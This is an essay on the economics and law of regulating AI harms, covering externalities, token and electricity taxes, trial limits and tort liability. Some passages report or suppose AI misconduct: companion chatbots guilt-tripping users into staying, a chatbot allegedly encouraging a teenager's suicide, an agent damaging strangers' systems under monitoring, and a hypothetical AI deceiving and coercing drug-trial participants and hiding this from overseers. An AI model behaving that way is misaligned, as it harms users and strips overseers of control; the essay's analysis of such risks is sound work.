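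Loss of control is the possibility that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend and that people can't stop it. In the worst cases, it would harm everyone, including the developer's staff and shareholders. This gives the company some reason to be careful, but not enough, because it would receive much of the profit from taking the risk and bear only a tiny part of the loss. Most of the people exposed to the risk, including those not yet born, have no say in whether it is taken.

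Some experts think this risk is high and others think it negligible. Their disagreement affects how much to spend on preventing the harm, but the harm is external either way because it would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

### Harm to the people who use AI

Harm that a companion chatbot does to its own user is an internality, not an externality, if the user misjudged the chatbot or was manipulated by it.

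Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied 1,200 conversations on six popular companion apps in which the user said goodbye. In more than a third of these conversations, the chatbot used emotional pressure to try to keep the user there, such as by making them feel guilty about leaving. In experiments, this pressure led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

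A tax is a poor way to deal with this. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and two users each expect $30 of value from it. One gets that value, but the other gets only $5 and so loses $15 a month. A $25 tax would lead both to cancel. That is the right decision for the second user, but the first would lose a service worth $10 more than it cost. A ban on guilt-tripping people who try to leave would help the second user without making the first worse off.

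Some harms to users are better described as failures of information. If an app passes private conversations to advertisers without its users' knowledge, a clear notice may be enough for them to decide sensibly. A notice does less for someone who knows the app is wasting their evenings but can't stop. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in 2022 that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, so economists can sometimes measure such internalities at least as well as external harms.

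On the narrow reading of the principle, government should not regulate the harm AI products do to their own users. That view has some merit, because an official who has never been lonely may see no worth in a companion chatbot that its user values. It is much less persuasive for children, who can't agree to use a product as adults can. It also assumes that only the user is harmed. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. If they are right, his use of the product also caused them a terrible loss.

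### Benefits that spill over to outsiders

The argument for taxing external costs also supports subsidising external benefits. Google DeepMind has published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, which biologists can use for free. When a company's AI finds a flaw in widely used software and the maintainers fix it, everyone who runs that software is safer. A company that considers only its own profit will do too little of this work, and a subsidy equal to the external benefit would correct that.

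These benefits can be large. In a 2013 paper on American companies' research spending, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated two effects on other firms: the knowledge those firms gained and the customers they lost. The total return to society was more than twice the return to the company that paid for the research.

AI companies sometimes claim much more than this. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the value of their innovations. Most of the other 98% reaches customers through lower prices, and those customers are parties to the sale, so the estimate doesn't justify an enormous subsidy. Pecuniary gains and losses have to be treated alike, so an AI company can't count cheaper translation as an external benefit while dismissing translators' lost fees as a price effect.

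The subsidy should also go to the activity that produces the benefit. Paying a company to find and fix flaws in public software rewards work that benefits outsiders, whereas a general subsidy for AI would also fund uses that harm them, such as fraud, and the pollution AI causes.

### What counts as a harm

The examples so far have mostly relied on common sense about what counts as harm. Common sense can't settle the question when people disagree, because almost anything a person does affects somebody else.

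Coase made the problem harder by arguing that harm is reciprocal. One of his examples was an English case decided in 1879. A confectioner had been pounding sugar in his kitchen for more than twenty years when the doctor next door built a consulting room against the kitchen wall and complained about the noise. The doctor won. The noise harmed the doctor, but stopping it would harm the confectioner, and there would have been no conflict if the doctor had built his room somewhere else. Coase thought the court should have asked which harm was more serious.

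Coase was right that both parties cause the conflict. A software maintainer could avoid malicious code from AI agents by refusing all contributions from strangers, and residents could avoid a data centre's smoke by moving away. But most people would say that the residents have a right to clean air, or at least a better claim to it than the company has to cheap power. Since both parties cause the conflict, this judgement can't come from the facts about cause and effect alone.

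The philosopher Debra Satz argues in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010) that almost every transaction affects third parties. Economists call only some of these effects externalities, so she concludes that they must be relying on an unstated moral theory of which effects matter. An economist can reply that any effect counts if people would pay to prevent it. This reply doesn't need a moral theory, but it has some strange results.

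Suppose a company offers AI imitations of dead relatives. Each of its 10,000 customers would pay $50 a year more than the price to keep the service. A million other people find the idea disgusting, and each would pay $1 to stop it. With a ban, the customers would lose $500,000 and the critics would gain $1 million, so the economist should recommend one, even though none of the critics has used the service or met anyone who has.

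Claassen's *Externalities as a basis for regulation* starts from the harm principle, the idea in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. It then uses a theory of basic interests to decide what counts as harm. Smoke from a turbine counts because people have a basic interest in their health, while disgust at a stranger's chatbot does not count.

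Claassen illustrates this with the Supreme Court's 2012 ruling on the Affordable Care Act, which required most Americans to have health insurance. Supporters of the law argued that people without insurance pass their hospital bills on to everyone else. That is true, but only because American hospitals must treat emergencies whether or not the patient can pay. If the law let hospitals turn away patients who can't pay, most of this external cost would disappear. Hardly anyone wants that, because most people already believe everyone should have emergency care. So the supposedly economic argument depends on a judgement about basic interests.

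The test gives sensible answers in most cases of moral offence. It also distinguishes critics of the imitation service from a woman who finds fake sexual images of herself online. Other people may be disgusted by the images, but she loses her privacy and perhaps her job. A widow who learns that strangers are chatting with an imitation of her husband falls between the critics and this woman, and it isn't obvious which of her basic interests is at stake.

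Competition for status raises a better objection to Claassen. Suppose 200 students are competing for 100 university places, and each spends $500 on an AI tutor. If they all improve equally, the same 100 get in, and apart from whatever they learned, the students have wasted $100,000. The economist Robert Frank has argued that such spending harms everyone else in the race and that governments should tax it. Falling a few places in a ranking hardly sets back a basic interest, so Claassen's test would not justify restricting the spending. Yet all the students might vote for a limit. A government could justify the limit as a solution to a co-ordination failure without claiming that any student had harmed another.

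Discrimination is hard for both approaches to handle. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening tools had rejected him because of his age, race and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. If software rejects people in this way, an economist weighing costs and benefits might find only a small loss, because the employers still fill their vacancies and many of the rejected applicants find work elsewhere. The economist might even have to count the satisfaction of employers who dislike older colleagues as a benefit.

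Claassen can say that everyone has a basic interest in fair access to work. But the software has treated an applicant unjustly even if that person finds an equally good job the next day and so loses very little. To cover this case, the list of basic interests has to include something like being treated as an equal. That interest is vague enough that critics of the imitation service could also try to invoke it, perhaps by arguing that fake people insult human dignity. Claassen's test is an improvement because it makes the moral argument visible, but people will still disagree about what belongs on the list.

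### What a total of costs and benefits leaves out

Adding up harms leaves out rights, even when there is an agreed list of harms. Suppose a government calculated that each act of discrimination by hiring software costs its victim $1,000 on average, and taxed the developer that amount. A developer that saves $1,200 each time would pay the tax and continue. A corrective tax on smoke should work this way, because some smoke is worth tolerating, but a tax on discrimination looks like selling permission to break the law. Faivre and Cen, who generally favour taxing AI, accept that privacy violations and discrimination may be poor candidates for a tax. A prohibition fits these harms better, even if enforcing it costs more than the victims would have paid to avoid them.

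A total also leaves out how the harm is distributed. Suppose a company can put its gas turbines near either of two towns, each with 1,000 residents, and the smoke would cause the same illnesses in both. People in the richer town would each pay $400 a year to avoid the smoke. People in the poorer town would each pay $100, only because they have less money. Measured by what people would pay, the damage is $400,000 a year in the richer town and $100,000 in the poorer one, so choosing the site with the lower total would put the turbines near the poorer town.

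American agencies avoid the worst of this by putting the same value on preventing a death whatever the victim's income. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that the cost of a harm is what people would pay to avoid it, but officials adopted the practice because the public would not tolerate a government that valued a poor person's life at a quarter of a rich person's.

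## Taxes and approval rules when the size of the risk is disputed

A tax of $20 a load worked in the brick market because officials could count the loads and knew how much damage the smoke did. For most of AI's external harms, officials lack at least one of those numbers, and people disagree most about the gravest risks. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so he could speak openly about AI's dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton think such fears are overblown. All three have won the Turing Award. A government that wants to act on external costs has to choose a policy before experts settle that disagreement.

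### What a tax on AI would have to measure

A corrective tax needs a quantity that inspectors can measure, an estimate of the harm each unit does, and a taxpayer they can find. Faivre and Cen add that the taxpayer must be able to reduce the quantity, or the tax won't change anyone's behaviour. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. A company that had paid it would have no new reason to make its next model safer, though the tax might be a fair way to share the gains from AI.

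The harm per unit can vary widely. Using a gallon of cooling water harms the neighbours more in a dry region than in a wet one, so a single national tax rate would be too low in some places and too high in others.

Taxpayers can be hard to define as well as to find. One firm gathers data, another trains a model on it, and a third adapts the model for its own customers. If legislators tax "developers", they must decide whether a hospital that retrains a purchased model on its own records counts as one. If it does, the hospital may use the model unadapted to avoid the tax, even though the adapted version would serve patients better. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing firms as AI firms if they market their products as AI. That would discourage exaggerated claims, but a firm could escape the tax by dropping the label without changing the product.

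### Taxes on electricity, computation and tokens

| What the government taxes | Harm it tracks best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres | Pollution from power stations, if the rate depends on the fuel | What people do with the AI |
| Computation | Electricity use, and roughly how capable a model is | What people do with the AI |
| Tokens sold to users | Harm that grows with the use of paid services | Training, and models that firms run on their own machines |

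Electricity is the easiest of the three to measure, because utilities already meter it. Virginia's legislators have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Hebous and Vernon-Lin proposed a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024. Bornstein and Bedi object that it would penalise data centres that run on clean energy. They are right if the aim is to reduce emissions, because a site powered by wind would pay the same rate as one powered by gas. A tax on emissions would avoid this.

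A tax on computation would apply to the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that chips perform, in both training and everyday use. The EU's AI Act already treats the computation used in training as a rough sign of a model's capability and risk.

Tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. AI companies often charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, a company that billed $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so a company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centres abroad. The proposal exempts sales from one business to another, as well as AI companies with little revenue.

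Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOPs because a FLOP tax would raise less as models become more efficient. If a company found a way to generate the same website with half the operations, its FLOP tax would fall by half, although the model would replace just as much paid work as before. A token tax would stay the same. Irwin and colleagues want to replace the revenue that governments lose when AI displaces workers, so they see the falling FLOP tax as a defect. In a pollution tax, the fall would be an advantage because it would reward the company for using less electricity.

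A token tax also depends on companies reporting honestly. A company could report fewer tokens than it sold, or run a cheaper model than the one it advertised. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud provider hosting the model check the count. If that failed, the company would pay a standard amount for that type of model, much as Norway taxes oil at an official price. Auditors would inspect the model itself only as a last resort. But researchers have not yet worked out reliable outside counts or standard rates, so for now inspection would be the only option. A firm that runs a free model on its own chips also has no cloud provider to check its count.

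None of these taxes would do much about misuse. Suppose a fraudster spends $20 on tokens to write messages that defraud victims of $50,000, and a student spends $20 on tokens to revise for an exam. A 10% tax charges each of them $2. A rate high enough to deter the fraudster would drive away every student, because the harm depends on the content of the tokens rather than their number.

Bornstein and Bedi would use tradable allowances instead of a tax. Each large company would receive free allowances for the power it uses to run its models, calculated as

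allowances = recent computation × benchmark efficiency × an adjustment for the company

A company that used less power per operation than the benchmark could sell its spare allowances. This would reward efficiency, but it isn't a true cap like the one on sulphur dioxide, because a company that does more computing receives more allowances later. Bornstein and Bedi also exclude training, the stage at which a model acquires dangerous abilities, from their scheme because they fear harming research.

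### A developer and a regulator who disagree

Even perfect measurement would not show in advance how much harm a new model will do. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines what a government should do when it and the developer disagree about the size of that harm.

Their model covers two periods and has one developer, a regulator and a population of identical households. In each period the developer decides how many people can buy its AI product. Buyers benefit from it, but every household suffers some harm, which grows with the number of users. As the only seller, the developer charges buyers the full amount the product is worth to them.

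The developer can begin with a trial. The more people take part, the more likely the trial is to produce useful evidence:

π = (m/κ)^α

Here π is the probability of learning something, m is the number of trial users and κ is the number that would make learning certain. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that even a small trial is likely to be informative. Everyone sees the results, which reduce but do not eliminate uncertainty about the harm. The developer can then withdraw the product, which stops the harm.

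Developers release too readily for two reasons. Let u be the value of the product to a user, N the number of households, and h the expected harm that one person's use does to each household. Then

- the developer releases the product if u ≥ χh, using its own estimate of h
- the regulator would release it if u ≥ (N + χ)h, using society's estimate

The term χ is 1 if the developer suffers as much as a household and 0 if it doesn't suffer at all. With a million households, the developer counts at most about a millionth of the harm. It is also more optimistic than the regulator, so its estimate of h is lower.

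A tax can correct the first error but not necessarily the second. Suppose a product is worth $5 to each user. Society expects each person's use to do $8 of harm to others, while the developer expects $2 and would suffer none of it. The government will charge the developer for whatever harm occurs. The developer expects to earn $5 per user and pay $2, so it goes ahead, even though society expects a net loss of $3 per user.

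Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this tax would work perfectly if the developer and society agreed about the risk. It fails here because the developer doesn't believe it will ever have to pay most of the tax.

### Why taxes get the size of a trial wrong

Charging the $8 in advance would make the developer lose $3 per user by releasing the product, so it would not release it to everyone. But it might still run a trial that is much too large.

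To put numbers on this, suppose the product is either harmless or does $10 of harm per user. The regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that it is harmful and the developer thinks 20%, which gives the expected harms of $8 and $2. There are 900,000 potential users, and only a trial on all of them would be certain to reveal the truth. Let α be ½, and let a trial that works settle the question completely, which is simpler than in the original model. If the two periods matter equally, the best trial size is

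m = (Λ/2)² × 900,000

where Λ is the expected gain from learning the truth, per potential user, divided by the expected loss on each trial user.

The regulator expects to lose $3 on each trial user. It sees a 20% chance that the product will prove harmless, in which case everyone can use it in the second period and gain $5 each, so learning the truth is worth $1 per potential user. Λ is therefore 1/3, and the best trial has 25,000 people. The developer also loses $3 on each trial user, because it pays $8 and charges $5. But it is 80% sure that the product will prove harmless and free of tax, so learning the truth is worth $4 per potential user to the developer. Its Λ is 4/3, and it runs a trial on 400,000 people.

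| Policy | Users in the first period | Chance of learning the truth | Net result over both periods, as the regulator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax or rule | 900,000 | 100% | −$5,400,000 |
| Tax on the harm that occurs | 900,000 | 100% | −$1,800,000 |
| Tax of $8 in advance | 400,000 | 67% | −$600,000 |
| Ban | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| Trial limited to 25,000, then approval or withdrawal | 25,000 | 17% | +$75,000 |

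If the regulator knew what the developer believed about the risk, it could correct the tax. A charge of $17 per trial user would bring this developer's trial down to 25,000 users. But a developer who agreed with the regulator about the risk would respond to the same charge by testing the product on only about 1,600 people, with a 4% chance of learning anything. The right tax for that developer is $8 per user. The regulator can't rely on asking developers what they believe, because they would all claim to be worried in order to pay the lower rate. The best it can do is choose one rate that is roughly right on average.

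A limit on the number of users avoids this problem. With no tax, both developers want a trial of at least 25,000 users, so a limit of 25,000 leads them to run trials of exactly that size, whatever they believe about the risk.

In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax could achieve the same thing if it took away everything the developer stood to gain from a trial of any other size. Such a tax would effectively be a limit on numbers.

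### The approval rule and what it demands

Their recommended policy has two stages. First, the regulator allows full release if the product's value to users at least equals its expected harm, and otherwise allows only a fixed-size trial. Second, it reviews the results and either approves the product or orders its withdrawal.

Financial regulators already do something similar. Since 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has let firms test new products on a limited number of customers in a "regulatory sandbox", an idea that more than 50 other regulators have copied. The EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes. Developers sometimes limit a product's release voluntarily, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, developers run such trials but make them too large.

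The rule is hard to apply. The regulator has to estimate the product's value, the expected harm and how quickly a trial would reveal the truth, and it needs the power to withdraw a product that people have started to rely on.

The regulator also has to be right about the risk, or at least closer than the developer. The results in the table depend on the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's 20% estimate is correct, the limited trial is worth $675,000 and the tax on actual harm is worth $6.3 million. The approval rule then loses more than $5.6 million compared with the tax, mainly because the trial usually reveals nothing and the product stays off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs and assume that no developer is more worried than the regulator. They therefore show what a regulator should do if its judgement is sound, but not that its judgement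 is better than a developer's.

Neither developers nor officials are neutral judges of the risk. Developers profit from optimism about it, while officials are more likely to take the blame for a disaster they allowed than for a useful product they delayed. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging for actual harm works well when developers know much more about the risk than the regulator does and the two disagree little. They think this may explain why the United States relies mostly on damages paid after harm, while Europe has chosen bans and advance testing.

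A trial also has to be able to reveal the harm in question. It may show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but if the company picks trustworthy people for the trial, it won't show what criminals would do with the product. And if an AI model adds a one-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic each year, a trial that ends without a pandemic is almost no evidence of safety. Red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make an AI model do harm, can fill part of the gap, but the theoretical model leaves it out for simplicity.

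The case for approval is stronger if users misjudge the product. In the basic model, they notice any harm it does to them and pay less for it, which gives the developer some reason to be careful. Suppose the $5 product also does its users $2 of harm through manipulation. The developer can charge only $3 if they notice the harm, but it can still charge $5 if they don't, so this internality doesn't reduce its revenue.

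An approval rule gives officials much the same power that the Civil Aeronautics Board used to keep out new airlines. A law can forbid refusals that merely protect existing companies and require officials to publish their reasons, which would make abuse easier to spot. But officials who want to protect an incumbent could still exaggerate a newcomer's risks when nobody can measure them.

### When a tax set in advance is enough

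*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) is more favourable to taxes. In its model, firms choose between two new technologies. Either may turn out to be harmful, and people find out only by using them. After the first period, the government taxes each technology by its expected harm, given the evidence so far. Firms then adopt the right technology, and scientists work on the right one too, provided that extra research effort pays off in a particular way.

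Gans's result conflicts less with that of Guerreiro and colleagues than it seems to. Everyone in Gans's model has the same estimate of the risk, and the tax takes effect after the first evidence comes in, so it doesn't have to control the size of a trial. Guerreiro and colleagues also find that a tax can produce the right decision in their second period. Taxes fail in their model at the earlier stage, when the evidence is thin and people interpret it differently, as is still the case for many of AI's most serious risks.

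Gans also gives a good reason to prefer a tax to a ban when both are workable. Suppose a technology is worth $5 to each user but is known to do $8 of harm. A ban and an $8 tax would both keep it off the market. If researchers could double its value to $10, it would be worth having despite the harm. The tax leaves a reason to fund that research, but a ban removes it because nobody could sell the improved version.

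However, governments may find it hard to tax a technology that nobody has proved harmful. Suppose the improved technology competes with a newer one that is worth $5 and has a 50% chance of doing the same $8 of harm. The improved technology is better for society, because it yields $10 − $8 = $2 per user while the newer one yields $5 − $4 = $1 on average. But if the government taxes only proven harm, the $8 tax leaves users with $2 from the improved technology, while they keep the full $5 from the newer one, so they choose the newer one. Gans concludes that the tax on proven harm should be lower than the harm in such cases. In this example, any tax below $5 would lead users to the better choice. An AI regulator that penalised only the models it had studied closely would make the same mistake and push customers towards models it knew less about.

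### Waiting, or learning by use

A government that doesn't know how dangerous a technology is could slow everyone's adoption of it until the risk is known. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study this option in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, using a model where society learns about the risk over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, usually slow at first and faster later. Faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly if the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity.

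As Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains, the reason for delay is that changing course is easier before many industries depend on the new tools. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that treating every industry alike is generally not enough. A tax high enough to keep an unproven AI system out of a power station's control room would also keep it out of a video game studio, where a failure would do little harm. According to Quartz, they suggest combining a tax with rules that confine the technology to low-risk industries at first.

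In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans objects that this depends on how people learn about harms. If people discover harms only by using AI, delaying adoption delays both the harms and their discovery. Faster adoption may then be better, especially if it is reversible.

An example shows when each side is right. Suppose a product gives each user $5 of benefit per period, but there is a 40% chance that it also does $10 of harm per period. Its expected value is $1 per user in each of two periods. If people learn after the first period whether the product is harmful and can still stop using it, they keep it only if it is harmless. The expected value of the second period then rises to 60% of $5, or $3.

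| Expected gain per user over two periods | Release now, with withdrawal possible | Release now, with no way back | Wait for one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can learn the truth without using the product | $4 | $2 | $3 |
| People learn the truth only by using it | $4 | $2 | $1 |

Waiting is the best policy only if release is irreversible and people can learn the truth some other way. The release of most AI products is partly reversible, because a company can switch a service off but its customers may already have dismissed the staff who used to do the work. How people can learn about a risk also varies. They can find out how a chatbot affects lonely people only if lonely people use it. Researchers can learn a good deal about whether a model will help someone make a weapon by testing it in a laboratory, and finding out through real use would be too dangerous.

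### Prices, quantities and harm that nobody can undo

A government can tax an activity and let firms decide how much of it to do, or it can limit the amount and let firms bear whatever it costs to comply. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which works better when firms know their own costs and the government doesn't.

Suppose every ton of smoke does $20 of damage, however much smoke there is. A tax of $20 a ton is then right whatever it costs firms to cut smoke, because they will make every cut that costs less than $20 a ton and no others. A fixed limit on smoke would be too strict if cuts proved expensive and too loose if they proved cheap. Suppose instead that a power line can carry 100 megawatts and fails above that. If the price of using it is slightly too low, demand reaches 101 megawatts and the whole district loses power. A 100-megawatt limit prevents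 this whatever the users' costs are.

Most cases fall somewhere in between. If the costs and benefits of each further cut follow straight lines, the expected advantage of a tax over a limit is

σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here σ² measures the government's uncertainty about firms' costs, c is how steeply the cost of further cuts rises, and b is how steeply the benefit of further cuts falls. A limit works better than a tax when b is greater than c. For the smoke, b is zero, so the tax works better. If c is small, even a slightly wrong tax leads to a large change in how much firms cut.

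Weitzman's rule doesn't settle disputes about risk, because uncertainty about the harm does not usually favour either policy. A government that misjudges the harm will set the wrong limit just as easily as the wrong tax. Guerreiro and colleagues raise a different objection to taxes, which is that firms respond to a tax on future harm according to their own beliefs about that harm.

That objection is most serious when harm is irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model's weights and nobody can recall them. Most of the damage comes from the first public copy, so a tax can't help by encouraging developers to publish in moderation. A prohibition works even on a developer who doesn't believe in the danger, whereas that developer will publish despite a tax on future harm, and if they are wrong, paying the tax won't undo it.

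Irreversibility alone does not justify a ban. If a release can't be undone, Guerreiro and colleagues would permit it when the benefit to users at least equals the expected harm, and forbid it otherwise. In their model, nobody can learn how harmful the product is without releasing it, so there is no reason to wait. If laboratory tests could show this, waiting may be better even for a product that looks worthwhile on average, as in the example where waiting is worth $3 and an irreversible release is worth $2.

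A government can apply different policies to different things a developer does. It could tax the carbon dioxide from a company's data centres, since the damage from one more ton hardly depends on how much that company has already emitted. Officials then wouldn't have to decide which uses of AI deserve the electricity. The same company might need permission to publish the weights of its most capable model, and could first offer the model on its own servers, where the company can still switch it off.

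## Liability and insurance for harm already done

Unlike an approval rule, liability law doesn't require officials to decide beforehand how dangerous a product is. If the product injures someone, a court measures the injury and orders whoever caused it to pay. A firm that expects such an order has a reason to consider outsiders' losses before it acts. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell counts it as an advantage of liability that, unlike a corrective tax, it doesn't need an official estimate of the harm. The developer has to judge the risk in advance instead, with its own money at stake.

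### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, the usual rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Courts apply strict liability mainly to unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

Suppose a company's AI agent works on customers' computer systems but occasionally gets into a stranger's system and does $10 million of damage. The developer can ignore the problem, run an automatic monitor, or run the monitor and also pay people to review what the agent does.

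| Precaution | Cost per year | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Developer's expected cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Monitor | $200,000 | 4% | $400,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Monitor and human review | $700,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $900,000 | $700,000 |

With no liability, the developer would take no precaution and leave strangers with an expected loss of $1 million a year. The best precaution is the one that minimises

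x + p(x)h

where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that care, and h is the harm. The monitor has the lowest total, $600,000. Under strict liability the developer pays the whole total, so it chooses the monitor. Under negligence, a court that does the same sum treats the monitor as reasonable care. A developer that runs one owes nothing after an accident, so it also chooses the monitor.

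*Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out other differences between the rules. A court only has to measure the harm under strict liability, while under negligence it also has to work out how much care was worth taking. If courts often get this wrong, firms may take too much care in order to avoid liability. Under either rule, a court can refuse damages to a stranger who left a system unprotected, which allows for Coase's point that both parties may be able to prevent a harm.

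Strict liability also affects whether the developer sells the agent. Suppose the agent earns $550,000 a year before these costs, and nobody else gains from it. Under negligence, the developer pays for the monitor and keeps $350,000, while strangers expect to lose $400,000. The developer keeps selling the agent even though society is $50,000 worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to cover the strangers' losses and would lose $50,000, so it withdraws the agent.

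In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil prefers strict liability partly because it rewards research. Suppose $100,000 of research a year would halve the accident rate of the monitored agent. Under strict liability, the developer would save $200,000 in damages, and the agent would become worth selling. Under negligence, the research would save the developer nothing, because courts expect only precautions that are already well established.

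In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence partly because AI can benefit outsiders as well as harm them. If the agent also finds security flaws whose repair is worth $100,000 a year to strangers, its total value is $650,000, more than the $600,000 it costs society. Strict liability would still drive it off the market, because the developer would pay for strangers' losses without being able to charge for their gains. A court judging negligence can weigh those gains against the losses. Weil would reward such benefits with grants and tax credits instead, but that works only if the government pays them.

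Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence covers failures that nobody could have predicted. Weil argues that it doesn't, because the developer missed no reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court took this view of drug companies in 2014, when it held that a company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. In its answer to the lawsuit over the 16-year-old's suicide, OpenAI argued that it had tested its model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. It did not argue that such behaviour was impossible to foresee.

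Victims may struggle to prove carelessness when the company holds the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calls this "an impossible burden" and wants strict liability for catastrophes caused by the most powerful models. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence when a model behaves badly enough, for example when a chatbot encourages suicide. That would remove much of the burden when a model malfunctions. It would help less when a criminal misuses a model that works as intended, because the harm alone is weak evidence of negligence.

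### When liability works better than safety rules

Four considerations decide whether liability or safety regulation controls a risk better, according to Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*:

- whether firms or regulators know more about the risk
- whether a firm could pay for all the harm it might cause
- whether it might escape being sued
- how much each system costs to run

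Frontier developers, which build the most capable models, know far more about their systems than any regulator does, which is an argument for liability. But even they don't yet understand some of the worst risks, and the prospect of lawsuits gives them a reason not to investigate. Test results can show that a company was careful, but they can also show that it knew of a danger, which exposes it to punitive damages on top of compensation. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. He suggests raising damages for companies that failed to investigate or to hire independent auditors, but doubts that this would be enough.

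A firm's ability to pay matters most for catastrophes. A firm worth $10 billion that causes $1,000 billion of harm can lose only what it has, which is 1% of the damage. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. If the chance of this catastrophe is one in 1,000 each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the firm's expected loss is only $10 million. A precaution that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm to society by $500 million a year. Under strict liability, it would reduce the firm's expected loss by only $5 million, so the firm would not take the precaution.

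Negligence works slightly better here. A firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens, so the same precaution would save it the full $10 million. It would spend $8 million on a precaution it would have rejected under strict liability, but still not $50 million. Ramakrishnan adds that a firm already facing ruinous claims may take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

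Some AI developers are worth far more than $10 billion and could pay for much larger accidents, but their market value depends mainly on the profits investors expect, which could vanish after a disaster they caused. Guerreiro and colleagues find that once a developer's losses are limited, damages paid after the harm no longer lead it to make the right decisions, even if it agrees with the regulator about the risk.

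Developers can also escape being sued. If hackers use a model on the developer's servers to attack a company, the logs may show which model they used. If they use a copy of published weights, the company may never find out. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a reason to publish weights, the riskier kind of release. Medical AI raises a similar problem of proof, because a patient could get worse because of the AI's error, the disease itself or a failure to take the medicine. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* finds that liability works well if the records can separate these causes.

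Shavell proposes making up for missed lawsuits by raising the damages in the cases that succeed. If only one victim in four could win compensation for a $10 million accident, the developer should pay $40 million to each victim who wins. Alternatively, the government could add a tax, though officials would then have to estimate the risk after all. With the monitor running, the expected harm is $400,000 a year and the developer expects to pay $100,000 of it in court, so the tax would be $300,000.

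Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives, and ordinary insurance compensates people much more cheaply. So the main case for liability is that it prevents accidents. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), the law professor Mark Geistfeld warns that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises the cost of insuring them by more than the extra safety is worth. Courts spend money only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator costs money every year, but with only a handful of frontier developers to supervise, that difference is probably too small to settle the choice between liability and regulation.

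Because these considerations conflict, Shavell (1984) concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that governments should generally use both liability and regulation. For AI, this suggests relying mainly on liability when victims can trace an accident to a developer that can pay for the harm, and mainly on safety rules when the harm would bankrupt the developer.

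### Weil's penalty for near misses

Weil thinks liability can do more than this. He proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, when a smaller accident shows that they took that risk.

In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky new drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. The drug then injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. A jury decides that deploying this system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

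The $2 billion covers the whole risk only if a developer that takes the risk is certain to face such a lawsuit. If only one in ten such deployments led to a smaller accident first, the damages would have to be $20 billion, and the firm worth $10 billion would again be unable to pay. Weil accepts that the scheme works badly if such accidents are rare.

American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's longer article, acknowledges that no court has based them on harm that never happened. Legislators could change those rules, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution would rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation. Weil's example requires 200 times. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples, but 200 would be extreme.

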